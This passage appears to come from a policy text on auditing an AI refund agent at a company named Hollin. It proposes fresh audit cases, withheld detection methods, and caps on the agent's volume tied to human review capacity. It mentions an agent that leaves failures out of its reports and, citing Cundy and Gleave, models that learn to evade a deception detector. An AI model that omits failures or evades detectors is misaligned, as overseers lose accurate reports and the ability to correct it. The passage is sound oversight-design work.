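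Staff then need to find out which part failed. Hollin is responsible for fixing a prompt that tells the agent to sound positive, and the developer for fixing a model that leaves out failures under every prompt. The next audit should use new cases. If the developer trains the model on the old ones, a good score may show only that the model has learned those cases or, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, how to evade the detector. The auditor should withhold some cases and at least one detection method from the developer.

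Besides fining the company, a regulator can limit how much the agent does. *Flow-by-Flow* describes how reviewers with more work than they can handle keep approving at the same pace but stop examining what they approve. If a failed audit means that Hollin's staff must check every refund, and they can properly check 100 a week, the agent should handle no more than 100 refunds a week until it passes.
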